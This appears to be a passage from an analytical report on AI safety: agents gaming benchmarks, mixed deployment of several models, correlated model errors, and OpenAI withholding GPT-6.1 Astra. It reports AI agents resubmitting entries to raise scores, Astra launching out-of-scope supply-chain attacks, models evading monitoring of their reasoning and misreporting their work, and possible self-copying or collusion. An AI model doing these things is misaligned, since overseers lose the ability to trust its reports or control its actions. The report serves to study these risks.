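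Some of the shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution tests for mathematics and code, presumably because those tests contained the same patterns. A method can therefore pass a test on unfamiliar data without solving the problem.

In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Most of the others involved disguising forbidden training data or misleading the reviewer about a plan. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported method. These results are reassuring about Opus 4.8, which still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor could miss much more cheating by a different model.

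Researchers outside Anthropic have had similar problems with teams of four to six Claude agents. According to the logs, an agent in one seemingly successful run had abandoned the practice test and worked directly on the held-out score, which it received after every submission. Another had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in the hope that one would score higher by chance. A third run, in which an AI judge graded a written argument, went much worse. After about 150 submissions the text had hardly changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it in the hope of a higher grade. When the researchers asked for better research, the agents kept trying to raise the score.

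The most successful of these runs had a scoring test that was far too easy. Since the agents couldn't raise their scores on it, they built harder tests and used those to improve their methods. They did the same when the researchers repeated the run. This suggests that the pressure to raise a score causes some of the trouble, though it isn't enough evidence to recommend using bad tests.

### Where held-out tests stop

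The August held-out tests are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of the selection benchmarks, because the agents received no feedback from these tests and the tests played only a small part in choosing the methods. As with retraining, repeated searches in response to the held-out results would make these tests weaker evidence.

The tests were also deliberately close to the original problem. Each had to involve the same cause of failure as the selection benchmarks, but in a new setting. The deception tests covered only models that lie under pressure, not models that lie because someone has instructed them to. The power-seeking test used new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on. A good result therefore doesn't show that the model is honest or harmless in general.

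The study did not cover rare failures. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9, which left plenty of failures to reduce, and the average benchmark had around 200 examples. A benchmark that small would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand cases. An agent gets no feedback on a failure the benchmark misses, and could make it more common without anyone noticing.

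As with repeated retraining, this risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose one method in a thousand does well on every test but gives the model a new fault that the tests don't measure. A search of 150 attempts then has a 14% chance of including such a method. The search won't necessarily choose it, but it may if the fault also raises the score. An agent with aims of its own could create such a fault on purpose, since it controls the program that builds the training data. In the August study, the agents, the code monitor, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models, so they might have missed the same things.

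A developer can limit this danger by inspecting the winning method before using it on an important model. The winning dataset for Opus 4.8 had 2,400 examples, which a person could read in 20 hours at 30 seconds each. That would cost about $3,000 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. Reading the examples won't reveal everything that training on them might do, but it is a check that doesn't depend on the benchmarks or on another Claude model.

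## Deploying several different models instead of one

Even after an extensive search, a developer may have ten candidates that all passed its tests and no way to tell which are safe. It could run thousands of copies of the one it trusts most, but if that model has hidden aims, so does every copy. It could instead deploy all ten, hoping that some are safe and will limit the damage the others can do. Whether this helps depends on how the danger grows with the share of unsafe models and how correlated the models' faults are.

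### Varied research and varied deployment

The proposal resembles an older and less risky one. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that nobody knows how future AI systems will work, so research teams should start from different assumptions. Some might test today's systems, expecting future ones to be similar, while others derive safe designs from first principles. She thought research was worthwhile if it covered reasonable assumptions that other groups had neglected, even if some of the work proved useless.

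A useless research project wastes money and time, but an unsafe model in service can do harm. If ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Ten independent models that each have a 10% chance of being unsafe have the same 65% chance of including at least one unsafe model. This calculation is a reason to vary research but a reason against varied deployment, unless the safe models help protect people from the unsafe ones.

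A developer can also apply many safety methods to a single model. *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (Nardo, 2022) suggested combining many unreliable methods in case no single one is good enough. Nardo distinguished this from varied research, which most people support because they hope to find the one method that works. In a reply, John Wentworth objected that most ideas for aligning AI fail in roughly the same cases and for roughly the same reasons. Charlie Steiner added that engineers don't get a working fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty designs that don't work. Wentworth's objection also applies to deploying several models, since models trained by methods that fail in the same cases may all be unsafe at once.

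### When variety lowers the risk

In *Ensuring safety in mixed deployment*, a blog post from February 2026, Nardo gives a simple mathematical model of the choice. The AI models come from a shared base process, which produces unsafe models with probability p. Each model independently departs from the base with probability e, which makes it safe if the base is unsafe and unsafe if the base is safe. When e is 0, the models are all safe or all unsafe, like copies of a single model.

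The *danger function* gives the probability of catastrophe when a share x of the deployed models is unsafe:

d(x) = c xⁿ,

where c is the probability of catastrophe if all of them are unsafe. The exponent n determines the shape of the curve. If n is 3, a half-unsafe population is only an eighth as dangerous as a wholly unsafe one. If n is 1, it is half as dangerous, and if n is 0.5, it is 71% as dangerous.

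With very many models, the unsafe share will be close to 1 − e if the base is unsafe and close to e if it is safe. The overall risk is therefore

risk = p c (1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − p) c eⁿ.

A small increase in e lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the two rates of change against each other shows that more variety helps as long as

p(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ > (1 − p)eⁿ⁻¹, or equally ((1 − e)/e)ⁿ⁻¹ > (1 − p)/p.

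If p is 20%, the right-hand side of the second form is 4. With n = 3, the left-hand side is the square of (1 − e)/e, which is greater than 4 when e is less than 1/3. With n = 1, the left-hand side is always 1, so variety helps only if the base is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

The table gives the risk when p is 20% and c is 1.

| Exponent n | No variety | e = 0.1 | e = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
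| 3 | 20% | 14.7% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 44.3% | 62.5% |

In the row for n = 1, variety increases the risk because it makes the average model less safe. The base is safe four times out of five, so departures from it make safe models unsafe more often than they make unsafe models safe. At e = 0.1, the average share of unsafe models rises from 20% to 26%. The curve has to bend enough to offset this increase, which at e = 0.1 requires an n of about 1.45 or more. With n = 1.2, the best value of e is about 0.001, and it lowers the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points.

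The results would be better if the developer could find variants that were each as trustworthy as the base and had independent faults. Exactly 20% of a very large population of such variants would be unsafe, and the risk would be only 0.8% with n = 3 but still 45% with n = 0.5.

Nardo also states that any variety hurts when n is below 1. That is true for the values in the table but not when the base is very likely to be unsafe. With p = 90% and n = 0.5, setting e to 0.1 lowers the risk from 90% to 88.5%. This exception matters little in practice, because nobody should deploy models that are 90% likely to be unsafe. A developer with a tolerable fallback should also refuse a 9% chance of catastrophe. But if other safeguards reduced c to one in a thousand, every risk in the table would be a thousand times smaller, and the comparison between one model and many would not change.

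Variety helps less when the base is more trustworthy. If p is only 1% and n is 3, the best e is about 0.09, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.83%.

The formula also underestimates the risk of small deployments. With three models, n = 3 and e = 0.1, the risk is 17.5%, not 14.7%, because all three models may be unsafe by chance, or a safe base may produce one or two unsafe models. With ten models, the risk is 15.4%. With three models and e = 1/3, it is 18.3%, which removes most of the benefit shown in the table.

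*The Case for Mixed Deployment*, an earlier post by Nardo, considers a developer that trusts one type of model more than nine others. There is a 20% chance that all ten types are unsafe and a 20% chance that none is. Otherwise, the trusted type has a 10% chance of being unsafe and each of the others has a 20% chance, all independently. If n is 5, the risk is 26% with the trusted type alone and about 20% with the best mix, in which the trusted type makes up about a fifth. No mix can reduce the risk below 20%, because that is the chance that every type is unsafe. If n is 1 or less, the developer should use only the trusted type.

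### Can one safe model protect people from the others?

Nardo expects deploying several different models to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because one good model seems more likely to prevent a catastrophe than one bad model is to cause it. Nardo finds three arguments for this most persuasive. A safe model could expose the signals that unsafe models use to coordinate. It could point out flaws that they have hidden in code. It could also do its best on tests of ability, which would reveal what similar models can do even if they pretend to be weaker.

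The argument about tests of ability is the strongest, because the developer doesn't have to trust what the safe model says. If it solves a hard problem, models from the same base can probably solve it too. But the developer learns only how dangerous the others might be, not which of them are unsafe. A safe model that finds a hidden flaw in code can also prove its claim by supplying the input that triggers the flaw, though it may miss a flaw that a capable model has hidden well. The argument about signals is weaker, because a model that differs enough from the rest to be safe may also differ too much to recognise their signals.

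When a safe model can't prove its claim, people have to decide which model to believe. Nardo accepts that safe and unsafe models might accuse each other, but argues that the dispute would at least show that one of them is unsafe. That may still be hard to act on, because a right answer can be difficult to pick out from wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The wrong answers in this test were mistakes, and deliberate deception by unsafe models could make the right answer even harder to pick out.

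However, a single unsafe model might copy itself to an outside server, leak secrets, blackmail an employee, insert security flaws or sabotage research. Nardo suggests that corrupting 5% of the work might be enough to sabotage some research tasks. If one unsafe model can cause a catastrophe alone, deploying more models increases the danger, as it did in a race between agents where a single harmful run was enough. Nardo considers leaks, sabotage and blackmail the most serious of these dangers, and hopes that security measures can deal with them. If those measures fail, having a majority of safe models may not help.

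In an intermediate case, the developer assigns a single critical decision to a randomly chosen model. The probability of disaster is then proportional to the share of unsafe models, so n is 1.

A reader of *The Case for Mixed Deployment* questioned whether a half-unsafe population would be half as dangerous as a wholly unsafe one. Suppose an unsafe model that handles all the work has a 30% chance of stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the developer deploys one model that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the risk is 15%. Deploying a mix, with a random half of all actions coming from an unsafe model, is better only if it brings the risk below 15%. The reader thought that giving the unsafe model half as many opportunities would make very little difference, and had spoken to two researchers in the field who agreed. Having a safe model watch an unsafe one might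 reduce the risk more, but the reader was unsure that it would halve it.

These numbers determine the exponent n. If the mixed population reduced the risk only from 30% to 25%, n would be about 0.26, and variety would be a serious mistake. If it reduced the risk to 10%, n would be about 1.6. The reader proposed an experiment to estimate n, in which a team would use two powerful models, either of which might be unsafe, to write code without letting hidden flaws through.

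About 500 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents stayed out of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the attack still happened. This shows that harmless agents don't offer protection just by being present. It is weak evidence about what a safe minority could do, because the agents had not been deliberately varied and nobody had asked them to report one another.

Since different harms have different curves, a developer shouldn't expect a single exponent to describe them all. Let a share w of the total danger follow the curve for n = 0.5, while the rest follows the curve for n = 3. With p = 20% and e = 0.1, the risk is

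14.7% × (1 − w) + 44.3% × w.

This exceeds 20%, the risk without variety, once w is above about 18%. The same calculation applies to a developer who is unsure which of the two curves is right. It would need to be at least 82% confident in the favourable curve before choosing variety, because variety lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points if that curve is right and raises it by about 24 if it is wrong. Nardo's arguments make the favourable curve plausible for harms that take time and cooperation, but they don't justify that much confidence about harm in general.

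Unsafe models of different kinds might also be less dangerous together than copies of one unsafe model, because their aims could conflict and they might find it harder to coordinate. Nardo's formula leaves this out, so it somewhat overstates the risk of deploying different models. Another reader raised the opposite possibility, that unsafe models might share a bias and collude.

### Training techniques that fail in the same conditions

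The developer also needs to make its models differ. It could train each with a different alignment technique, but this does little good if the techniques fail for the same reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined how far the weaknesses of seven techniques overlap.

Three of the techniques adapt models with training methods that developers already use. RLHF relies on ratings from people, RLAIF on ratings from another AI model, and weak-to-strong training on teaching by a weaker model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems,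 and a stronger system learns from the combined results.

For each technique, Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might defeat it:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety;
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn to fake good behaviour early in training;
- AI systems collude;
- narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely (*emergent misalignment*);
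- judging work is not much easier than doing it;
- models extend the lessons of alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

They judged each of the 49 cases by arguing from the literature, without doing experiments. The table gives their verdicts, with a question mark for cases they found unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Ability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
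|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | fails | fails | – | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | ? | fails | – | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | – | – | fails | – | – | – | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | fails | – | – | – | – | – | fails |

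"Fails" here means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A company that trained one model with each of these three techniques would therefore have three models with nearly the same weaknesses. The repeated training attempts that all work or all fail have the same problem. Dung and Mai expect the two techniques with the most different weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, to be too expensive for most companies.

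Debate and representation engineering make a more promising pair, because bad generalisation is the only condition that defeats both. Dung and Mai suggest combining them in one model, if they are compatible. A developer who instead used each technique on a separate model would have one model vulnerable to early deception and another vulnerable to most of the other conditions, and might well have deployed an unsafe model whichever condition arose.

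The table probably overstates some overlaps, because Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that could defeat many techniques and left out weaknesses specific to one. It may also understate others. In their discussion, they say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, although the table marks it as safe from both. They also treat very high abilities as a way for Scientist AI to fail, where the table has a question mark. The study is better evidence that the cheap techniques share weaknesses than that any particular combination would work.

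### How alike the errors of language models are

Nobody has measured how strongly hidden aims are correlated across models, but several studies have measured the correlation of ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, which more models had answered, the figures were 42% and 13%.

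Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same basic design or were similar in size. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks only the most accurate models for a mixed population may therefore get less variety than expected.

Two otherwise unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer because the question makes it tempting. In the Colombian legal test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by checking how often other models chose the same wrong answers. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, pairs still made the same mistakes more often than chance would explain.

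They also looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together, which reflects how many patterns the texts share. They then removed the effect of how often each character appeared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not help predict shared failure, with corresponding figures of 0.141 and 0.139. A developer could use the compression measure to choose candidates, since it needs only 100 answers from each model, but the relationship was weak. It had the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was statistically significant on only four.

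Other researchers have expressed correlation as the number of independent models that a group is worth. If m models have an average correlation of r, the group is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models, which can never exceed 1/r however many the developer adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to AI models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. *SynthAVE* (2026) did so for judges of product labels, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) for models that sorted software. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and the formula gives the last figure in the table.

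| Study | Models or configurations | Average correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Combining models can still be useful. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* did better together than any one of them alone. The nine judges together, however, did about as well as the best single judge on one dataset and worse on the other two.

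Easy changes, such as a new prompt, seem to add little variety. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped much more than adding another prompt. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports similar evidence from studies in which AI models wrote several versions of the same software. In one study, a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models made the software more reliable, but the gain was less than half of what it would have been if failures had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the prompt or the programming language.

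Putting these correlations into Nardo's formula gives a rough idea of how much using different models could reduce the risk. With p = 20%, an e of 0.1 implies a correlation of 0.53 between the safety of any two models, the same as *SynthAVE* found for errors within a family. The correlation of 0.34 between families corresponds to an e of about 0.17, and the forecasters' 0.77 to about 0.04. With n = 3 and many models, the risk would be about 12% with the correlation between families and 18% with the forecasters' correlation. The minimum risk of 8.9% requires a correlation of about 0.07, far lower than any in the table.

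Different models' hidden aims could be more or less correlated than their wrong answers. Models may give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same texts, but acquire different aims because their companies rewarded different behaviour. But if models are unsafe because they pursue rewards by any means, companies that train in similar ways could all produce unsafe models, even if those models made quite different mistakes about law.

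### The cost of each extra model

The cheapest way to get several models is to train one base model and finish it in different ways. Nardo favours this because varying the early stages would require a separate initial training run for each model, which is prohibitively expensive. But sharing the initial training limits how much the models can differ, and every variant may inherit a fault that arises there. Nardo proposes judging how closely two models are related partly by the share of training steps they have in common, and by that measure these variants are closely related. One possible compromise is *gradient routing*, which trains different parts of a single network on different material so that the developer can remove parts to create variants. It is not yet known whether variants made this way have independent faults.

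Buying access to models from other companies would avoid the shared training run, but the developer would know less about how those models were made, and some might be less capable. Even if all the models were equally good, the developer would have to check each one, because a result for one configuration is poor evidence about another. With a risk limit of 1% and a 5% chance of error, certifying ten models takes 528 clean trials each, or 5,280 in all, compared with 299 for a single model.

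Those trials would still not show whether the models fail together. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if two models each fail independently on 1% of inputs, both will fail on only one input in 10,000. Measuring that rate takes tens of thousands of trials, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes. After release, evidence about each model would also accumulate more slowly, because each would handle only about a tenth of the work. But the developer could compare the models in real use and withdraw one that behaved suspiciously without stopping the whole service.

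The money might reduce risk more if spent elsewhere. In the example with p = 20% and n = 3, an e of 0.1 lowers the risk to 14.7%. Better training that reduced p to 14.7% would lower the risk just as much with a single model, and it would help regardless of the shape of the danger function. Reducing c, the danger when every model is unsafe, also always helps.

A developer could limit running costs by using several models only where a mistake would be most serious. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of a system's actions raises its total cost by only about 10%. It suggests using more heavily vetted models for critical tasks, such as work on new frontier models or moving a large company's database. Running ten models on that 0.1% would add less than 1% to running costs, though the developer would still have to build and check all ten.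 The saving depends on knowing in advance which tasks are critical. A model inclined to leak secrets or copy itself may be able to do so during a routine task that the developer left to a single cheap model.

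## Astra in 2026, one model restricted and the next withheld

A developer that can't afford to build ten models can still offer one model in several configurations, with tighter safeguards for most users than for a trusted few. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Later that month it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and kept GPT-6 Astra in service.

### One model under several sets of safeguards

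On September 1, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

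Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

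This skill is as useful for repairing software as for attacking it. A single set of safeguards would either hinder defenders or help attackers, so OpenAI planned several sets. It also made GPT-6 Cyber. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the model has extra training to limit it to targets that a researcher has permission to attack.

| Configuration | Who it is for | What is different |
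|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Astra | Businesses at first, then customers in general | Refusals, filters for cyber misuse, and a monitor that can stop a task |
| Astra for suspect accounts | Users whom OpenAI considers a higher risk | Refuses a wider range of cyber requests |
| Astra for advanced security work | A small group of testers, then the Daybreak Blue programme for defenders | Allows more cyber work |
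| GPT-6 Cyber | Researchers with permission to look for flaws | Further training for that job |

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with a different level of safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its June system card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Selling one model under two names does not provide the variety that Nardo hoped for, because if the model had a hidden aim, both products would have it.

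Strict safeguards also stop legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a flagged action, but if the action is part of a task that another company's software runs through the API, the task will stop.

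An example with invented numbers shows how such false alarms add up. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves a serious unauthorised action, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also stops one legitimate task in 1,000. It will stop about 111 legitimate tasks for each harmful one. If each interruption costs the user $20, preventing one harmful action costs about $2,200. That is worth paying to prevent an attack on a hospital, but not to prevent the deletion of a spare file.

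OpenAI also puts filters around Astra because it cannot rely on the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and these tests use unusually hard requests.

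### What a test of one configuration leaves open

Many of the published figures on Astra come from configurations that ordinary customers don't have. The V8 results are for the model with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports general safety tests run without the surrounding safeguards, because the company wants the model to behave well enough without them.

Both choices are sensible. A developer looking for dangerous skills should test the most permissive configuration, since a model that can't build an attack there probably can't build one behind stricter safeguards. But if a filter stops ordinary Astra from building an attack, the developer learns almost nothing about what somebody with Daybreak access could do.

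The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, checked Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (misuse filters) switched off. It looked for unrequested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other programs depend on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed a simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5. In some runs Astra carried on even after an explicit instruction that anything not on the target list was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden.

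The released configuration of Astra has filters and a monitor that might have stopped some of these attacks, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how often customers' copies attack other people's software. If these safeguards caught 95% of the attacks, about 1.5% of such runs would still end in one, and if they caught half, nearly 15% would. To find the true figure, a developer would have to run the whole configuration through the same scenarios. Multiplying the Institute's result by the monitor's usual miss rate wouldn't be reliable, because the attacks that Astra is most likely to complete may also be the ones that the monitor is most likely to miss. The Institute's result still shows how heavily the release depends on its filters, which matters if an attacker gets around them or steals the model.

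The missing safeguards can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also tested Astra without them and found the opposite ranking. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack and planted tempting targets around them. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In the Institute's test, Astra looked more dangerous than Sol by a factor of nearly five.

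The results may differ partly because OpenAI counted attempts, whereas the Institute counted completed attacks, which a more capable model will manage more often even if it is no more inclined to try. Astra would have to succeed in 4.6 times as large a share of its attempts as Sol for skill alone to explain the Institute's result. Training may also contribute to the difference, because OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions and had designed its test around a known incident. The model may therefore have learned to behave well in situations of that kind and not in others. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

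Astra may also have recognised that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the Institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

OpenAI had one test based on more ordinary work, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, but also that Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if it behaved just as badly. OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it told the model to evade monitoring, so the effect in ordinary tasks may be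 much smaller, but the flag count alone can't show whether Astra behaves better or is just less transparent.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the day the Institute published its results, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed the main point, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

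Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarises the newspaper's account as saying that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to accurately disclose what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the report didn't identify them, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. OpenAI says that the agent that contacted an outside chatbot during training on September 20 was a different model.

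The fault seems to have come with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", which means giving up before a task is finished. An agent that tries harder to get past obstacles may also try harder to get past the ones people put there on purpose. If it can't open a file, for example, it may look for somebody's password. Such an agent could easily score well on a test of how many tasks a model completes, much as the sycophantic GPT-4o update scored well on user approval. This time OpenAI gave more weight to the tests that counted against the release.

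OpenAI planned to find the cause and keep refining the same base model. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The evidence for the new version is mixed, including on how it reports on its work, one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1's release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. People outside OpenAI can't tell how much of the reporting problem the company fixed without GPT-6.1's score on the same test.

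GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores can't prove that, but they are weaker evidence if the model recognises more of the tests. OpenAI responded partly by restricting access further. At launch, it planned to offer the configuration with fewer cyber refusals only to Daybreak Red, a smaller group it approves separately.

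### What it costs to release nothing

Most customers could do without GPT-6.1 Astra for a while when OpenAI shelved it, because the fallback, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

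Suppose a candidate is worth g more than the fallback and adds a probability h of a harm of size H. Releasing it is worthwhile only if g is greater than h × H. If H is 1,000 and a good fallback leaves g at only 2, the company should accept an added risk of up to 0.2%. If the fallback were so old that g was 8, the company could accept up to 0.8%, so having the good fallback cuts the acceptable risk to a quarter.

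Competition can cancel this benefit. If the company would also lose customers worth 6 by holding back the candidate, releasing it is again worth 8 to the company, and the acceptable risk returns to 0.8%, even though the candidate is no safer or more useful than before. Losing customers to a rival hurts the company but hardly hurts society, so a company that counts this loss will accept more risk than the public should want it to.

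Cancelling GPT-6.1 carried commercial risks for OpenAI. Jackson notes that users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. In August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) had reported that OpenAI was pausing some work, days after Anthropic insisted that it had no need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But customers got an upgrade, GPT-6.2, only 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1. In November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nobody can isolate the effect of one cancelled release on that figure, but the decision clearly did not ruin the company.

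Turning down GPT-6.1 also left OpenAI with the risks of its fallback, the model the Institute had just criticised. OpenAI still had to decide separately whether that model should stay in service.

Jackson thinks that OpenAI probably made the right decision but that no private company should make it. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because a company's rivals may not show the same restraint. The Institute's work shows that a government body can find serious faults in a model before it goes on sale. But the Institute did not publish those findings until Astra had been on the market for 25 days.

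### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can try to protect itself from this pressure by promising in advance to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early company policies that set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the company's version of that pledge and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, both from February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

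The condition makes sense given what a company achieves by pausing alone. Suppose two evenly matched companies each have an unsafe model ready. Each release causes an expected harm of 2 to each company. A company that releases alone gains 6 in new business, and the other loses 4. If both release, neither gains any business.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0 | −6 |
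| Company releases | 4 | −4 |

The numbers are the company's own results. The company is better off releasing whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival, so both release and end up at −4, although both would prefer 0. A company that pledges unconditionally to pause risks −6 and prevents only its own half of the harm.

The same table also supports the critics. If a rule requires a pause only from a company with a significant lead, neither company has to pause when they are level, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. Jackson's objection to relying on companies' good intentions also applies. If the companies can reach 0 only by holding back together, they need an agreement or a law that binds them both.

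The result depends on how much harm the companies expect to suffer themselves. If each release reduced both companies' payoffs by 10 instead of 2, each would be better off holding back whatever the other did. This may help to explain why OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, after its agents had attacked other organisations. The pauses also show that the title of Transformer's article was too strong. A company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders can't rely on it to do so.

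### Safety cases before training continues

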